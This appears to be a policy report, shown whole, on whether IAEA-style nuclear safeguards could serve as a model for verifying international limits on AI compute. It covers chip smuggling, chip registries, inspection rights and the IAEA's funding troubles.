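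200,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × (90 × 86,400 seconds) ≈ 6.2 × 10²⁶ operations

That is more than Grok 4 took. The missing share would also contain more computing power every year. *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* found that the computing power sold each quarter is growing about 2.5-fold a year. If that trend continues, the world total will be around 50 million by the end of 2026, and 1 percent of it will be half a million.

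At the Rokkasho reprocessing plant, the instruments introduce an error of 1 percent that better bookkeeping cannot remove. With chips, the error would come from missing records and smuggling, which governments can reduce, though they are doing badly at present. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that by the end of 2025 smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China in breach of American export controls, with a 90 percent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central estimate is about 3 percent of the world's stock.

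Epoch AI made the estimate in two ways. First, it took the nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents allegedly diverted, according to indictments and news investigations, and scaled the figure up by assuming that about a quarter of smuggling comes to light. Second, it multiplied the number of Chinese dealers by their likely sales. The results, 530,000 and 700,000, agree fairly well, but both depend heavily on guesses about unobserved activity.

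One of the cases closely resembles "material unaccounted for" in nuclear accounting. Bloomberg reported that Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, while Nvidia's own survey of Megaspeed's sites found the equivalent of about 86,000. As with plutonium, the gap of about 50,000 does not prove diversion, and Epoch AI's model includes the possibility that none of these chips went to China.

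The smuggling took place without a chip registry, so the figures do not show that chip accounting would fail. Much of the trade also consists of small orders, and it is harder to train one very large model on chips spread among hundreds of buyers than on a single cluster. But the figures do show how much money there is in smuggling chips, and a treaty limiting AI would probably raise the price of smuggled chips.

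An agency that registered every new chip would soon have a record of most of the world's computing power, even if it never found all the old chips. A hidden stock of chips loses most of its importance within several years, as chips wear out and manufacturers sell far larger numbers of better ones. The IAEA has no such advantage with hidden plutonium-239, half of which remains after 24,000 years.

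### The IAEA's methods, one by one

The IAEA evaluates each state about once a year using three streams of information: what the state reports, what inspectors collect, and everything else, including news reports and tips from other governments. Krawec listed 24 tools from these streams and looked for an equivalent of each in model development and in compute. For each equivalent, she considered how technically difficult it would be, whether it needed international cooperation, who would be willing to introduce it, and how soon they could.

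Many of the 24 tools depend on measuring nuclear material and cannot be applied to AI without changes. This is a serious loss, because nothing in a data centre corresponds to the particles that inspectors collect with swipe samples. Tools that depend on documents and published information carry over best.

Krawec rates a database of open-source information as the most feasible option. The IAEA runs one that searches the web for keywords about nuclear technology, adds new items twice a day and tags each by country, facility and stage of fuel production. Analysts then spend between five minutes and an hour a day discarding irrelevant items. An AI version could collect model releases, research papers, patents and shipping records without any government's consent. Epoch AI already does part of this by publishing data on chips and data centres.

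She gives a middling rating to voluntary reporting, under which states tell the IAEA more than their agreements require, such as details of trade in uranium ore. AI developers do something similar when they publish system cards, which describe a model's abilities, risks and testing. They could also report their compute use, known cases of misuse and the results of attempts to break their safeguards. But a company would leave out anything it wanted to hide.

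Krawec gives inventory lists a low feasibility rating, the lowest of the three tools. Nuclear operators must list every item of material at a site, and a data centre operator could confidentially list its chips, servers, memory, network equipment and cooling systems. Krawec sees no conceptual problem with this, but says nobody has the authority to demand it. Her ratings therefore measure how easily somebody could introduce a tool now, not how much it would reveal. Inspectors would still need an inventory, because without one they would have nothing to check the chips against.

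### Optimism in 2023

*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) is the most thorough attempt to draw lessons for AI from nuclear verification. It covers treaties against the spread of nuclear weapons, American and Soviet limits on missiles, and bans on nuclear tests. Baker did the work mainly as a contractor for OpenAI's policy researchers, just before the idea of an IAEA for AI became popular.

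In each group, the strongest widely used system of checks had no known major failure, while weaker predecessors had missed important violations. Baker found no state that had tried to divert a significant quantity of nuclear material from a facility under comprehensive safeguards. But inspectors working under comprehensive safeguards alone had missed secret facilities in Iran, Iraq, Libya and Syria. The Additional Protocol had a better record, but Baker described it as nearly untested against secret weapons work, and a clean record is weaker evidence when few states have tried to cheat.

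Baker then asked what could stop governments from accepting similar checks on AI, and concentrated on secrecy, cost and the lack of legal precedent. Arms inspectors had overcome worse secrecy problems. Under New START, the 2010 treaty between the United States and Russia, the host country opened the front of a missile but draped a soft cover over the warheads, so inspectors could count them without learning their design. An equivalent for AI would let inspectors confirm how much computing a chip had done without reading the model's weights.

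He concluded that the foreseeable problems would be no worse than those governments had managed in nuclear arms control, provided that engineers and governments prepared for them. Engineers had to develop secure, affordable ways to check chips without exposing their users' secrets, and governments had to set up a limited inspection system early, with powers they could easily extend. IAEA safeguards had grown in this way, from research reactors to all declared plants in a country and then, after Iraq, to undeclared ones.

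Baker's "qualified optimism" covered only very large training runs on specialised chips, and it rested on the assumption that nobody could get around the rules by using ordinary chips. Baker also expected governments to tolerate less for AI safety than they had for nuclear security. More than three years later, neither preparation is complete.

### What is ready in 2026

Ansari's April 2026 survey is a good guide to how far the engineering has come. It rates the readiness of 20 methods for monitoring AI hardware, verifying claims about it or enforcing rules on it. Some methods appear at more than one readiness level because a simple version is ready before one that could withstand a hostile government.

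| Readiness | Main methods |
|---|---|
| Usable now | Cloud companies' records, recognition of training at cooperative sites, rough power monitoring, customs data, site inspections, export controls, reporting of large runs |
| Needs engineering but no new research | Chip registries, identity checks on cloud customers, software that locates chips |
| Needs research | Tamper-resistant counters on chips, proof of how a developer trained a model, off-switches built into chips |
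| Speculative | Training runs that start only when several parties approve them with cryptographic keys |

A simple way to check a chip's location is to time its reply to a server at a known place. The server sends a request that only that chip can answer. No signal travels faster than light, which covers 300 kilometres in a thousandth of a second, so a reply within two thousandths of a second means the chip is at most 300 kilometres away. Ansari cites an estimate that a few dozen such servers would cost less than $1 million over several years.

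Finding out what a chip has computed is much harder. The H100 already counts its own operations, but Nvidia included the counters to help engineers find faults, and software can access them. A treaty would need counters that an owner could not alter without being detected. Ansari cites estimates of 18 months to 4 years to develop such mechanisms, and another 4 years before enough of the world's chips have them.

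To prove how it trained a model, a developer could save copies of the weights at intervals during training and record which data it used between them. An inspector would repeat the training for a few of those intervals and check that each produced the next saved copy. Repeating 1 percent of the run of 3.1 × 10²⁶ operations would take 1,000 of the same chips 90 days. The inspector would also need a computer that both sides trusted. Nobody has yet shown that the method is secure against a developer determined to cheat.

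Ansari asks that tampering with a chip leave evidence, the same standard an IAEA seal meets, rather than that the chip be impossible to break. This is sensible, because a government with a good laboratory can open almost any chip, though it could hardly open thousands one by one. A more serious danger is that somebody compromises the chips during design or manufacture, because every chip would then have the same flaw.

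Ansari's main conclusion is that the methods a treaty needs most are the least ready. This is true of checks on what chips have computed, but less so of checks on where they are. He rates power monitoring, chip registries and site inspections highly for use in a treaty, and all three are usable now or nearly so. Governments could therefore start counting chips long before anyone can verify a training run. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* recommends combining several imperfect methods so that one covers another's weaknesses. Ansari's ratings are one engineer's reading of published work, and he notes that secret projects may be further ahead.

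Ansari also thinks time is short, because registries and built-in controls are practical only while a few companies make nearly all advanced chips. His rough guess is that this advantage could fade between about 2032 and 2036. If work on tamper-resistant counters began in 2027, they would be in wide use between mid-2032 and 2035.

### Software can be copied and chips cannot

Critics of the nuclear comparison point out that AI is software. A thief who copies a model's weights leaves the originals intact, so no later audit of them will reveal the theft. For the most sceptical view in the field, Ansari cites the scholar Mueller, who argues that AI compute is "just distributed computing". Mueller thinks governments could govern it only with total control of the world's computing infrastructure, which is at best unrealistic.

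Model weights do nothing without chips, and ten copies of a model on one chip do no more work than one copy. A thief needs a data centre to run a stolen frontier model for millions of users or as thousands of agents, and a larger one to train its successor. An agency that knew where the chips were could limit both, even if it never learned who had the weights. It would not need to control every computer, because phones and laptops are too slow to matter. This answers Mueller well as long as the models that governments fear need tens of thousands of specialised chips.

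Better algorithms are reducing that number. Suppose the compute needed for a given level of ability falls to a third every year. A model that takes 10²⁷ operations to train today, or about 320,000 H100s running for 90 days, would take 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations four years later. That would require only about 4,000 chips for the same period, and an inspectorate could easily overlook that many. Governments could keep lowering the ceiling, but Ansari cites a warning that limits strict enough to catch small dangerous models would also disrupt much harmless academic and business work. Algorithmic progress is the hardest to counter of the developments that weaken chip accounting, because it makes uncounted chips more dangerous each year.

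A second difficulty is that companies use many of their chips to run models. OpenAI divided its compute about evenly between running models and research in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). In 2024 most of the research share was used for experiments, so the final training runs that a treaty would cap were a fairly small part of the total. Models also give better answers when they are given more computing time per question, and a cap on training does not limit that time. Ansari found almost no work on how to govern this kind of computing. This difficulty is a good reason to count chips as well as training runs, because a chip stays on the register whatever its owner does with it.

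Developers can also spread training over many sites, which makes it harder to detect from power use or satellite images. Ansari reports that start-ups have trained models of up to 10 billion weights across continents over ordinary internet connections. In one project, the computers exchanged results only once every 38 minutes. These models are small: training one with 10 billion weights on a trillion tokens of text takes 6 × 10²² operations, about one five-thousandth of the run with 100,000 chips. Nobody has shown that the method works for frontier models, but if it does, inspectors will have to rely more on chip registers than on finding large buildings.

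Once a model's weights are published, no agency can recall them, however well it accounts for chips. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) found in June that the best open-weight models were about four months behind the best closed ones. In a November issue, Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) describe a controlled test in which one of them, GLM 5.3, built working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each. A small operator can run such a model on too few chips for any inspectorate to notice. A registry could still limit how many copies run at once. A ceiling on training could also delay the release of stronger models, but only if it applied to developers who publish their weights as well as those who keep them secret.

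## Where inspectors may go

IAEA inspectors can count only what governments let them see. The agreements that grant access range from rules for a single reactor to a protocol that lets inspectors ask to visit almost anywhere. The NPT Briefing Book's *Safeguards Agreements with the International Atomic Energy Agency* (2026) reprints the model texts.

### From a single reactor to a whole country

India, Israel and Pakistan still use the oldest type, the item-specific agreement, which covers only what it lists. Inspectors may check what a listed reactor produces, such as plutonium, wherever it goes next. They have no right to enter an unlisted reactor next door that the country built for itself.

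The five nuclear-weapon states have voluntary offer agreements. Each government offers a list of civilian facilities, the IAEA picks some to inspect, and the government can withdraw material later. The agency worded its conclusion for 2024 accordingly: material in the selected facilities "remained in peaceful activities or had been withdrawn from safeguards".

Nearly all other states have a comprehensive safeguards agreement. It covers all nuclear material in peaceful use, whether or not the government has declared it, but inspectors' routine access is much narrower. On a routine inspection, they may examine the records and visit only the "strategic points" in a declared facility, where the agency and the state have agreed that inspectors can measure material or monitor its movement. They usually give a week's notice, or 24 hours at plants that handle plutonium or uranium enriched above 5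 percent, but they may make some routine visits unannounced.

The agreement also limits how long they can stay. At a reactor, the maximum is 50 inspector-days a year. At a large plant that handles plutonium, it is

inspector-days per year = 30 × √(kilograms of plutonium held or processed in a year)

The Rokkasho reprocessing plant is designed to handle 8,000 kg a year, which limits inspection there to about 2,700 inspector-days a year, or nine inspectors working full time. Because the limit grows with the square root of the amount handled, a plant twice as large gets at most 41 percent more inspection, although its measurement error in kilograms doubles.

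About a hundred states with little or no nuclear material have signed a small quantities protocol, which suspends much of the comprehensive agreement. A country can qualify with up to 10 tonnes of natural uranium, which contains about 71 kg of uranium-235, just below the significant quantity of 75 kg. The original text, from 1974, excused governments from reporting what material they had and suspended the agency's right to check, so inspectors could not find out whether a country still qualified. The Board of Governors adopted a stricter text in 2005. The IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025) counts 13 states that still had the 1974 text in mid-2025, and the agency no longer draws any conclusion about them. An AI treaty would probably offer a similar arrangement to countries with few chips, and it should let inspectors confirm that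 the number is still small.

### How Iraq hid a weapons programme

Under Iraq's comprehensive agreement, inspectors visited the Tuwaitha research centre outside Baghdad about twice a year during the 1980s to check the fuel of research reactors supplied by France and the Soviet Union. They went to the strategic points, found the fuel in place and left.

In June 1981 Israel bombed the largest of these reactors before it started up, and Iraq turned to enriching uranium in secret. Its scientists revived a method from the Manhattan Project that separates isotopes with enormous magnets, and built a plant for it at Tarmiya, north of Baghdad. They also worked on centrifuges, with help from German engineers. Some of the research took place at Tuwaitha itself, in buildings that inspectors had no routine right to enter.

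The accounts for the declared reactor fuel were accurate, but after invading Kuwait in August 1990, Iraq began a crash programme to extract the fuel's highly enriched uranium, hoping to make one bomb before inspectors noticed. The bombing of Tuwaitha in January 1991 ended the attempt. After the war, the UN Security Council gave inspectors far wider rights in Iraq than any safeguards agreement does. Iraqi soldiers still fired warning shots in June 1991 while inspectors photographed trucks carrying the magnets away.

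The agency could already legally request access to undeclared places through a special inspection, but it had not known where to look. Western intelligence services had missed most of the programme too. Wider access would therefore have been of little use without more information, and the reforms that followed dealt with both. The agency could introduce some reforms under existing agreements, but others needed new legal authority, and in May 1997 the Board approved the Model Additional Protocol.

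### What the Additional Protocol adds

A state with the protocol in force must describe every building on its nuclear sites and supply a map. It must also declare its uranium mines, the factories that make items such as centrifuge rotors, its exports of specialised equipment, and its nuclear plans for the next ten years. It has to report research on enrichment or reprocessing even if it involves no nuclear material, a rule that would have covered much of Iraq's early work. Inspectors can compare all this with satellite images and trade records.

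They can then ask for what the protocol calls complementary access.

| Place | Minimum notice | What inspectors may do |
|---|---|---|
| Any building on a declared nuclear site, during another inspection there | 2 hours, or less in exceptional circumstances | Look around, take swipe samples, measure radiation, apply seals |
| The same buildings at other times | 24 hours | The same |
| Uranium mines and stores of uranium ore concentrate | 24 hours | Look around, count and sample material, examine records |
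| Other declared factories and laboratories | 24 hours | Look around, take swipe samples, measure radiation, check production and shipping records |
| Anywhere else that the agency names | 24 hours | Take environmental samples, then look around and measure radiation if the samples leave the question open |

The right in the last row closes the gap that Iraq used, except that a state "unable" to open a place the agency has named need only make every reasonable effort to satisfy the agency at a neighbouring one or by other means. The protocol also forbids inspectors to check declarations "mechanistically or systematically". They must explain in writing why they want access, and if they have found an inconsistency, they normally have to let the state explain it before they ask to visit. Even with these limits, inspectors used the new rights in 2019 and 2020, when Iran was applying the protocol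 provisionally, to take samples that revealed processed uranium at three places Iran had never declared.

The protocol is voluntary. By the end of 2025 it was in force in 144 states, and 12 more, including Iran, Belarus and Algeria, had signed it but not brought it into force. Argentina, Brazil, Egypt and Saudi Arabia had not signed. Some governments have made it compulsory among themselves. The IAEA's *Background document prepared by the International Atomic Energy Agency* (2025) notes that the treaty creating a nuclear-weapon-free zone in Central Asia requires its members to adopt the protocol, and to sell nuclear material only to non-nuclear-weapon states that have done the same.

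### What a government may refuse

A government may reject individual inspectors without giving a reason. Under a comprehensive agreement, the agency proposes each inspector and needs the state's consent. Under the protocol, a state that does not object within three months is considered to have accepted the inspector. If a state rejects so many inspectors that it impedes inspections, the Director General can take the matter to the Board. In 2023, Iran used its right to reject inspectors to exclude several of the agency's most experienced ones.

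State officials may accompany inspectors everywhere but may not delay them. Inspectors may not operate equipment or give orders to staff. Complementary access takes place during working hours unless the state agrees otherwise. A state can keep sensitive design documents on its own premises and have inspectors read them there.

States can also limit what inspectors see inside a building, which is called managed access under the protocol. A government may ask for it to protect commercial secrets, safety or information that would help others build weapons, but the arrangements must still let inspectors confirm that nobody is hiding nuclear work. The comprehensive agreement has an older version, in which the agency draws a boundary around a secret process and measures what goes in and comes out. In 2004 Brazil put panels around the centrifuges at its new enrichment plant in Resende, saying it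 was protecting its technology. After months of argument, the agency settled for measuring the uranium and viewing some of the surrounding pipes and equipment.

### What the agency was able to conclude

Each year the IAEA publishes a conclusion for every state it inspects. The wording depends on how much access inspectors had.

| Agreements in force in 2024 | States | What the IAEA concluded |
|---|---|---|
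| Comprehensive agreement and Additional Protocol, evaluation complete | 75 | All nuclear material was in peaceful use |
| Comprehensive agreement and Additional Protocol, evaluation still under way | 61 | Declared material was in peaceful use |
| Comprehensive agreement only | 31 | Declared material was in peaceful use |
| Comprehensive agreement with the old small quantities protocol | 15 | Nothing |
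| Item-specific agreement | 3 | The listed items were in peaceful use |
| Voluntary offer | 5 | Material in selected facilities was in peaceful use or properly withdrawn |

Of the 190 states where the agency worked, 137 had both a comprehensive safeguards agreement and the additional protocol, including one that also had the old small quantities protocol. The agency was prepared to vouch for all the nuclear material in only about 40 percent of the 190. For most of the others, it had not finished an evaluation or the state had not given it the necessary access, which does not mean that inspectors suspected anything.

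The figures for 2025 are almost the same. An EU (2026) statement to the Board in June reports 75 states with the full conclusion and 63 still under evaluation. Ukraine again did not receive the full conclusion, because conditions outside its control kept inspectors from some of its declared material. For several Iranian facilities, the agency could not draw any conclusion even about material that Iran had declared. Guinea and Somalia, which have little or no nuclear industry, brought their first comprehensive agreements into force in 2026. This leaves Equatorial Guinea as the only non-nuclear-weapon state in the NPT without one.

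The IAEA varies the number of visits among states with the full conclusion. Its staff work out each route by which a state could obtain material for a bomb and estimate how long it would take, using standard times for building and running a hidden plant. Routes of two years or less get the most attention, especially if they involve plutonium, highly enriched uranium or the plants that make them. By mid-2025 the agency had applied the latest version of this method to 45 states, and for almost all of them the expected number of visits stayed the same or fell. An AI agency could plan its work similarly, by estimating how quickly each country could assemble enough chips for a prohibited training run.

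### Why almost nobody demands an inspection

Before the protocol, special inspections were the agency's only way into an undeclared place without an invitation. The agency can ask for one if it considers a state's information inadequate. It must first consult the state, and it needs the state's agreement for the additional access. If they disagree, the dispute can go to the Board or to arbitration. If the Board decides that action is "essential and urgent", it can tell the state to comply without waiting for arbitration.

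The agency has carried out or formally demanded special inspections in only two countries. In 1992 Romania's new government invited one after discovering that the communist regime had secretly separated a little plutonium. In 1993 North Korea refused the agency's demand for one. The agency did not demand one in Syria, although Syria stopped cooperating after a single visit to a suspected reactor site that Israel had bombed in 2007.

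Asking for a special inspection amounts to a public accusation. The evidence often comes from another country's intelligence service, which may not want to reveal how it got the information. If the state refuses, the agency cannot force its way in. Inspectors have less reason to ask for special inspections in states that have accepted the Additional Protocol, because complementary access lets them pursue many of the same questions more quietly.

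Governments are also reluctant to accuse one another. Any member of the Chemical Weapons Convention can demand a challenge inspection anywhere in another member state, and stopping one takes a three-quarters vote of the executive council. No member has demanded one since the convention took effect in 1997. Several nuclear-weapon-free zone treaties also allow a member to complain about another and have inspectors investigate. According to the IAEA, no member had used these provisions by September 2025.

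The possibility of a challenge inspection may deter some cheating, but a government planning to cheat can see that nobody has demanded one in almost thirty years, even during disputes over chemical weapons in Syria.

### How intrusive past inspections were

In April 2026, Uppsala University's Alva Myrdal Centre held a research event on arms control and AI, where two teams used the centre's treaty database to compare inspection systems. In *Trust but Quantify*, Wan, Miars and colleagues scored 31 agreements from 0 to 100 for verification intensity. The score combines six factors: the number of verification mechanisms, the depth of inspectors' access, whether inspectors are independent, whether inspections start automatically, whether the treaty provides for satellites and other national means of surveillance, and how much of a weapon's life cycle the checks cover.

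| Agreement | Parties | Score |
|---|---|---|
| START I | United States and Soviet Union | 58.7 |
| New START | United States and Russia | 56.8 |
| INF Treaty on intermediate-range missiles | United States and Soviet Union | 53.7 |
| 2015 Iran nuclear deal | Iran, six powers and the EU | 48.8 |
| Open Skies Treaty on surveillance flights | More than 30 states at its height | 36.5 |
| Biological Weapons Convention | Nearly all states | 18.8 |
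| Antarctic Treaty | More than 50 states | 17.4 |
| Seabed Treaty on nuclear weapons | More than 90 states | 13.8 |

Agreements on the most dangerous weapons scored 14 points higher on average than those on less dangerous ones, but political conditions explained the outliers better than the danger of the weapons did. Washington and Moscow had similar reasons to demand strict checks and a similar ability to insist on them. Treaties with many members had weaker verification, even when the weapons were equally dangerous.

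The ranking is rough, because Wan and colleagues chose the weights themselves and the score reflects treaty text more than inspectors' practice. It puts the Antarctic Treaty, which opens every research station to inspection at any time, below the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no inspectors. The trade-off between wide membership and deep access is still plausible, and it also appears within the IAEA's system, where 182 states had comprehensive agreements in 2024 but only 137 had also accepted the protocol. Open Skies and the Iran deal are partial exceptions. The Iran deal had several parties, but inspectors had to verify the nuclear programme of only one.

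A strict AI agreement between the United States and China would cover most of the world's computing power. The two countries could accept deep inspection of each other while a wider group accepted lighter checks, much as the protocol adds to the comprehensive agreement. Wan and colleagues are doubtful about deep inspection. They expect governments to accept reporting rules and inspections in defined circumstances, but consider access to AI systems and training data much harder to justify.

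In *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?*, Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari examined 99 compliance mechanisms from 33 treaties concluded between 1959 and 2015. In treaties between two states, the parties inspected each other in 95 percent of cases. An international organisation's inspectors were used in 5 percent of cases under these treaties, compared with 47 percent under treaties with more members. International organisations were also eight to nine times as likely to monitor sites remotely. In 2025, for example, the IAEA carried out nearly 3,000 verifications in the field, maintained nearly 1,400 cameras and verified more than 24,000 seals, according to Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026).

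### Letting the data trigger an inspection

Andersson Sundén and colleagues propose an AI inspectorate that would rely mainly on continuous monitoring. It would collect figures on electricity use, chip exports and cloud computing, along with readings that companies volunteered. Inspectors would routinely visit the most important sites and investigate anomalies elsewhere. Some anomalies in computing would trigger an inspection automatically, so that no government had to accuse another. They argue that this matters most when the suspected violator has a powerful ally, because governments have been unwilling to request a challenge inspection in such cases.

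Under nuclear agreements, a state must send the IAEA a special report if it thinks it has lost more nuclear material than an agreed limit, and the IAEA may make a special inspection to verify the report. The state takes the measurements itself, but an AI agency would need readings that the operator could not falsify.

False alarms would be the main practical difficulty. If the agency monitored 1,000 data centres and its software wrongly flagged 1 percent of them each week, inspectors would have 520 false alarms a year to investigate, and companies would soon object. The agency could first ask the operator for an explanation, as the IAEA does, and send inspectors only if the answer was unsatisfactory. That would reduce visits but also give a dishonest operator some warning.

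An automatic rule is still a good idea, because it gets around the reluctance that has kept challenge inspections unused. It also makes an inspection less insulting, since every member faces the same threshold. But governments would have to agree on that threshold in advance, and a country could still refuse to let the inspectors in.

### Inspecting a data centre

The IAEA's agreements are with governments, but private companies own most of the largest AI data centres. Governments have dealt with private ownership before. US law requires the government to give a site's owner written notice of complementary access, and to seek a warrant if the owner does not consent. Inspectors also enter private chemical plants under the Chemical Weapons Convention, which is one reason Andersson Sundén and colleagues would model an AI agency on the convention's inspectorate.

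The Additional Protocol's rule on reporting research would be dangerous to copy for AI. A state must report nuclear research that it funds or controls, but for private research it need only "make every reasonable effort" to report it, and only if the work relates to enrichment, reprocessing or certain kinds of waste. Private companies do most frontier AI research, so the same wording would put the weaker obligation on the work that matters most.

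The notice periods would also need to change. Visits at 24 hours' notice would work for counting chips, because a day is too short to move 100,000 of them out of a building unnoticed, just as it is too short to remove every uranium particle from one. But a day is more than enough time to stop a training run and delete its files, so these visits would not be enough on their own to check what the chips had been used for.

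Companies would worry most about their model weights. A model with a trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up 2 terabytes and fits on a portable drive. An inspector who only counts chips does not need to connect anything to them, and the company could insist that phones and drives stay outside. The risk is greater if inspectors want to repeat part of a training run, which requires the weights and the data. They could do this on a computer that both sides trust, which would stay in the building and report only a pass or a fail.

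Permanent monitoring equipment would need a similar restriction. A meter limited to sending 1 kilobyte an hour could easily report a chip count or a power reading, but would take about 230,000 years to transmit those 2 terabytes. The host would still want to examine the meter for hidden transmitters, and the agency would want to check that the host had not tampered with it.

Even with limits on data transfer, inspectors would remember what they saw. The layout of a cluster or a new training method could be very valuable to a competitor, and inspectors might later work for one. The IAEA forbids its staff to disclose commercial secrets, and shares details with the Board only as far as safeguards require. An AI agency could do the same, but confidentiality rules would not reassure a government that believed an inspector was a spy. If the United States could reject individual inspectors, it would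 probably reject every Chinese one, and China would do the same to Americans. Inspectors from other countries, which have fewer experts in frontier AI, would then do most of the work.

Military data centres are the hardest case. A comprehensive safeguards agreement lets a state withdraw nuclear material from inspection for a non-explosive military use, such as fuelling a submarine reactor. The state must tell the agency how much it has withdrawn, but need not reveal anything classified about how the material is used. No state has yet withdrawn material in this way. Australia and Brazil plan to build nuclear-powered submarines, and the EU reports that the agency is still discussing the arrangements with the states concerned. In an AI treaty, a similar exemption could cover a large share of the world's most powerful computers, since any government could call a data centre military.

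The INF Treaty offers a better model. Andersson Sundén and colleagues describe how thirty American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk for thirteen years and monitored every truck that left, while Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah. Inspectors at the gate of a military data centre could count the chips going in and out without learning what the computers inside were doing. That would be enough to enforce a limit on the number of chips, but a limit on training would need checks inside the building.

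## The inspectorate's money and staff

Even where the IAEA has the right to enter a site, it needs money to send inspectors. In June 2026 the Director General, Rafael Grossi, warned the Board that the agency had enough money to operate only until mid-August. Members had approved a budget for the whole year, but many had not paid their share.

### Who pays for what

Most of the money for inspections comes from annual dues. The IAEA's *Scale of Assessment of Member States' Contributions towards the Regular Budget* (2025) bases each country's dues on its share of the UN budget, which depends mainly on national income, and adjusts the shares because the IAEA and the UN have slightly different members. The largest payer, the United States, has a basic rate of 25 percent. The 21 smallest payers each have a rate of 0.001 percent, or about €4,400 a year.

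The agency calculates the bill for inspections separately. For decades, 122 members paid less than their normal share of it, but the agency has phased out most of this discount. One group still pays 88 percent of its normal share, and 32 other members make up the difference.

The IAEA's regular budget for 2026 is €442.1 million, of which €439.0 million comes from dues and a little from other income. Of the total, €6.0 million is for buildings and major equipment. *The Agency's Programme and Budget 2026–2027* (2025) divides the rest among six programmes and lists further work that the agency can do only if donors pay for it.

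| Running costs in 2026, € million | Regular budget | Sought from donors |
|---|---|---|
| Verification | 171.4 | 40.2 |
| Management and administration | 94.6 | 8.3 |
| Nuclear techniques for health, farming and the environment | 48.5 | 23.8 |
| Nuclear power and science | 47.7 | 22.9 |
| Nuclear safety and security | 42.8 | 61.3 |
| Managing technical aid | 31.1 | 3.0 |

Technical aid projects, such as equipping a cancer clinic, cost another €129.1 million, nearly all of it from voluntary contributions.

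The agency therefore depends on donations for about a fifth of the running costs of verification. Its work on nuclear security, which includes protecting material from theft, depends on them far more. It gets €7.3 million from the regular budget and €43.0 million from donors. Donors can choose which projects to support. In The Korea Times' *Funding Crisis Leaves UN Nuclear Watchdog Begging for Resources*, John Carlson and John Tilemann, a former chief of staff to two IAEA heads, warn that this can give donors too much influence over the agency's priorities. Donor funding would also make it easy for a country under investigation to call the inspectors its rivals' employees.

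Members argue about the balance between inspections and technical aid, since many developing countries joined mainly for the aid. Iran's mission to the UN in Vienna (2026) complained in July that the agency spends most of its regular budget on safeguards and leaves aid dependent on donations. The first claim is wrong as stated, because safeguards take 39 percent of running costs, though the share is just over 50 percent if administration is excluded. The second is largely right.

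The statute allows a two-thirds majority to settle the budget, but members usually look for a text that everyone can accept. That makes it easier to keep spending flat than to raise it for inspections alone. For 2026 and 2027 the agency asked only for an adjustment of 3.8 percent a year for rising prices. Members refused it and froze the budget in cash terms:

2026: 442.1 × 0.038 ≈ €16.8 million

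2027: 442.1 × (1.038² − 1) ≈ €34.2 million

The agency loses €51.0 million over two years and has found €4.4 million in savings to offset part of it. Only about half of the 3.8 percent is forecast inflation, and the rest is a correction factor, so the agency's purchasing power may fall by closer to 4 percent than 8 percent by 2027.

Carlson and Tilemann trace the policy to the Geneva Group, mainly Western governments that pay much of the cost of UN bodies. In the 1980s the group began to insist that budgets rise no faster than prices, and later that they not rise at all. In the *EU Statement on Agenda item 5* (2026), the European Union's members called repeated freezes unsustainable but accepted another for 2027 "in the spirit of consensus".

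### Eleven days a site

In 2024 the IAEA had about 1,300 facilities and other locations under safeguards, and its staff spent roughly 14,000 days in the field. Dividing the 2026 verification budget and those field days by the number of sites gives:

€171.4 million ÷ 1,300 ≈ €132,000 per site

14,000 days ÷ 1,300 ≈ 11 days per site

Both averages overstate the money and time spent at the site, because the money also pays for laboratories, satellite images, software and analysts in Vienna, and the days include travel and rest. With nearly 3,000 verifications a year, a typical site gets two or three visits, each taking four to five days of staff time.

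The agency also has to spread its effort unevenly, which the averages don't show. States with little or no nuclear material need few visits, while a plant that handles plutonium may have inspectors on site whenever it is running. The agency is allowed roughly 2,700 inspector-days a year at the Rokkasho reprocessing plant. If it used them all without hiring anyone, that plant would take almost a fifth of its field time, and the average for all the others would fall to less than nine days.

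Carlson and Tilemann put the number of inspectors at about 800. Each would then spend fewer than 18 days a year in the field, so the figure probably includes many people who work mainly at headquarters. Salaries and benefits make up 74 percent of the agency's running costs. If the share is the same for verification, 800 people cost about €160,000 each, including pensions, insurance and other benefits. The agency also owes its former staff health insurance, which it valued at €409 million at the end of 2023. That is nearly a year's budget, and the agency has set nothing aside for it.

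A frozen budget therefore soon affects staff. The agency can postpone buying a camera, but it cannot easily replace an inspector with years of experience at a particular type of plant. It has already cut some staff benefits, and the European Union has warned that the agency must still be able to recruit and keep good people.

### Dues that arrive late

Even a generous budget helps only once members pay their dues. Payment is due on 1 January, or thirty days after the agency sends the bill if that is later. In May 2026 members still owed €124.2 million, and the European Union's *EU Statement on Agenda item 2* (2026) called the increase unprecedented. The debt equals 28 percent of the dues for 2025, although some of it may be older.

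A month later the agency was running out of cash. The *EU Statement Any other business Financial situation of the IAEA* (2026) noted that more than half of the members had not paid their contributions, including some of the largest contributors. The agency spends about €37 million a month, so it would need about €166 million to operate from mid-August to the end of December. The United States and China together owe 45 percent of the dues, or nearly €200 million a year. Carlson and Tilemann say that both have increasingly failed to pay on time. These two governments could therefore cause or fix the shortfall by themselves, whatever the other 178 members did.

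The United States has long paid many of its international dues late in the year because of how Congress budgets for them, and it has now also withheld money. The account that pays American dues to the IAEA and dozens of other organisations started fiscal year 2025 with $1.58 billion, according to a State Department notice to Congress. Congress cancelled $201.8 million, and the administration withheld another $521 million that it wanted to cancel, leaving $854 million.

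The agency did not close in August, because either enough money arrived or it postponed enough spending. On 9 September Carlson and Tilemann described the crisis as ongoing, while inspectors continued to visit Iran's Bushehr power plant. In October Stricker (2026), in *Washington Reportedly Limits Funding to Key WMD Verification Agencies*, reported that the United States was restricting money for two leading non-proliferation agencies, even though the State Department believed both advanced American security. In November the agency held its four-yearly safeguards symposium in Vienna, with about 1,000 participants.

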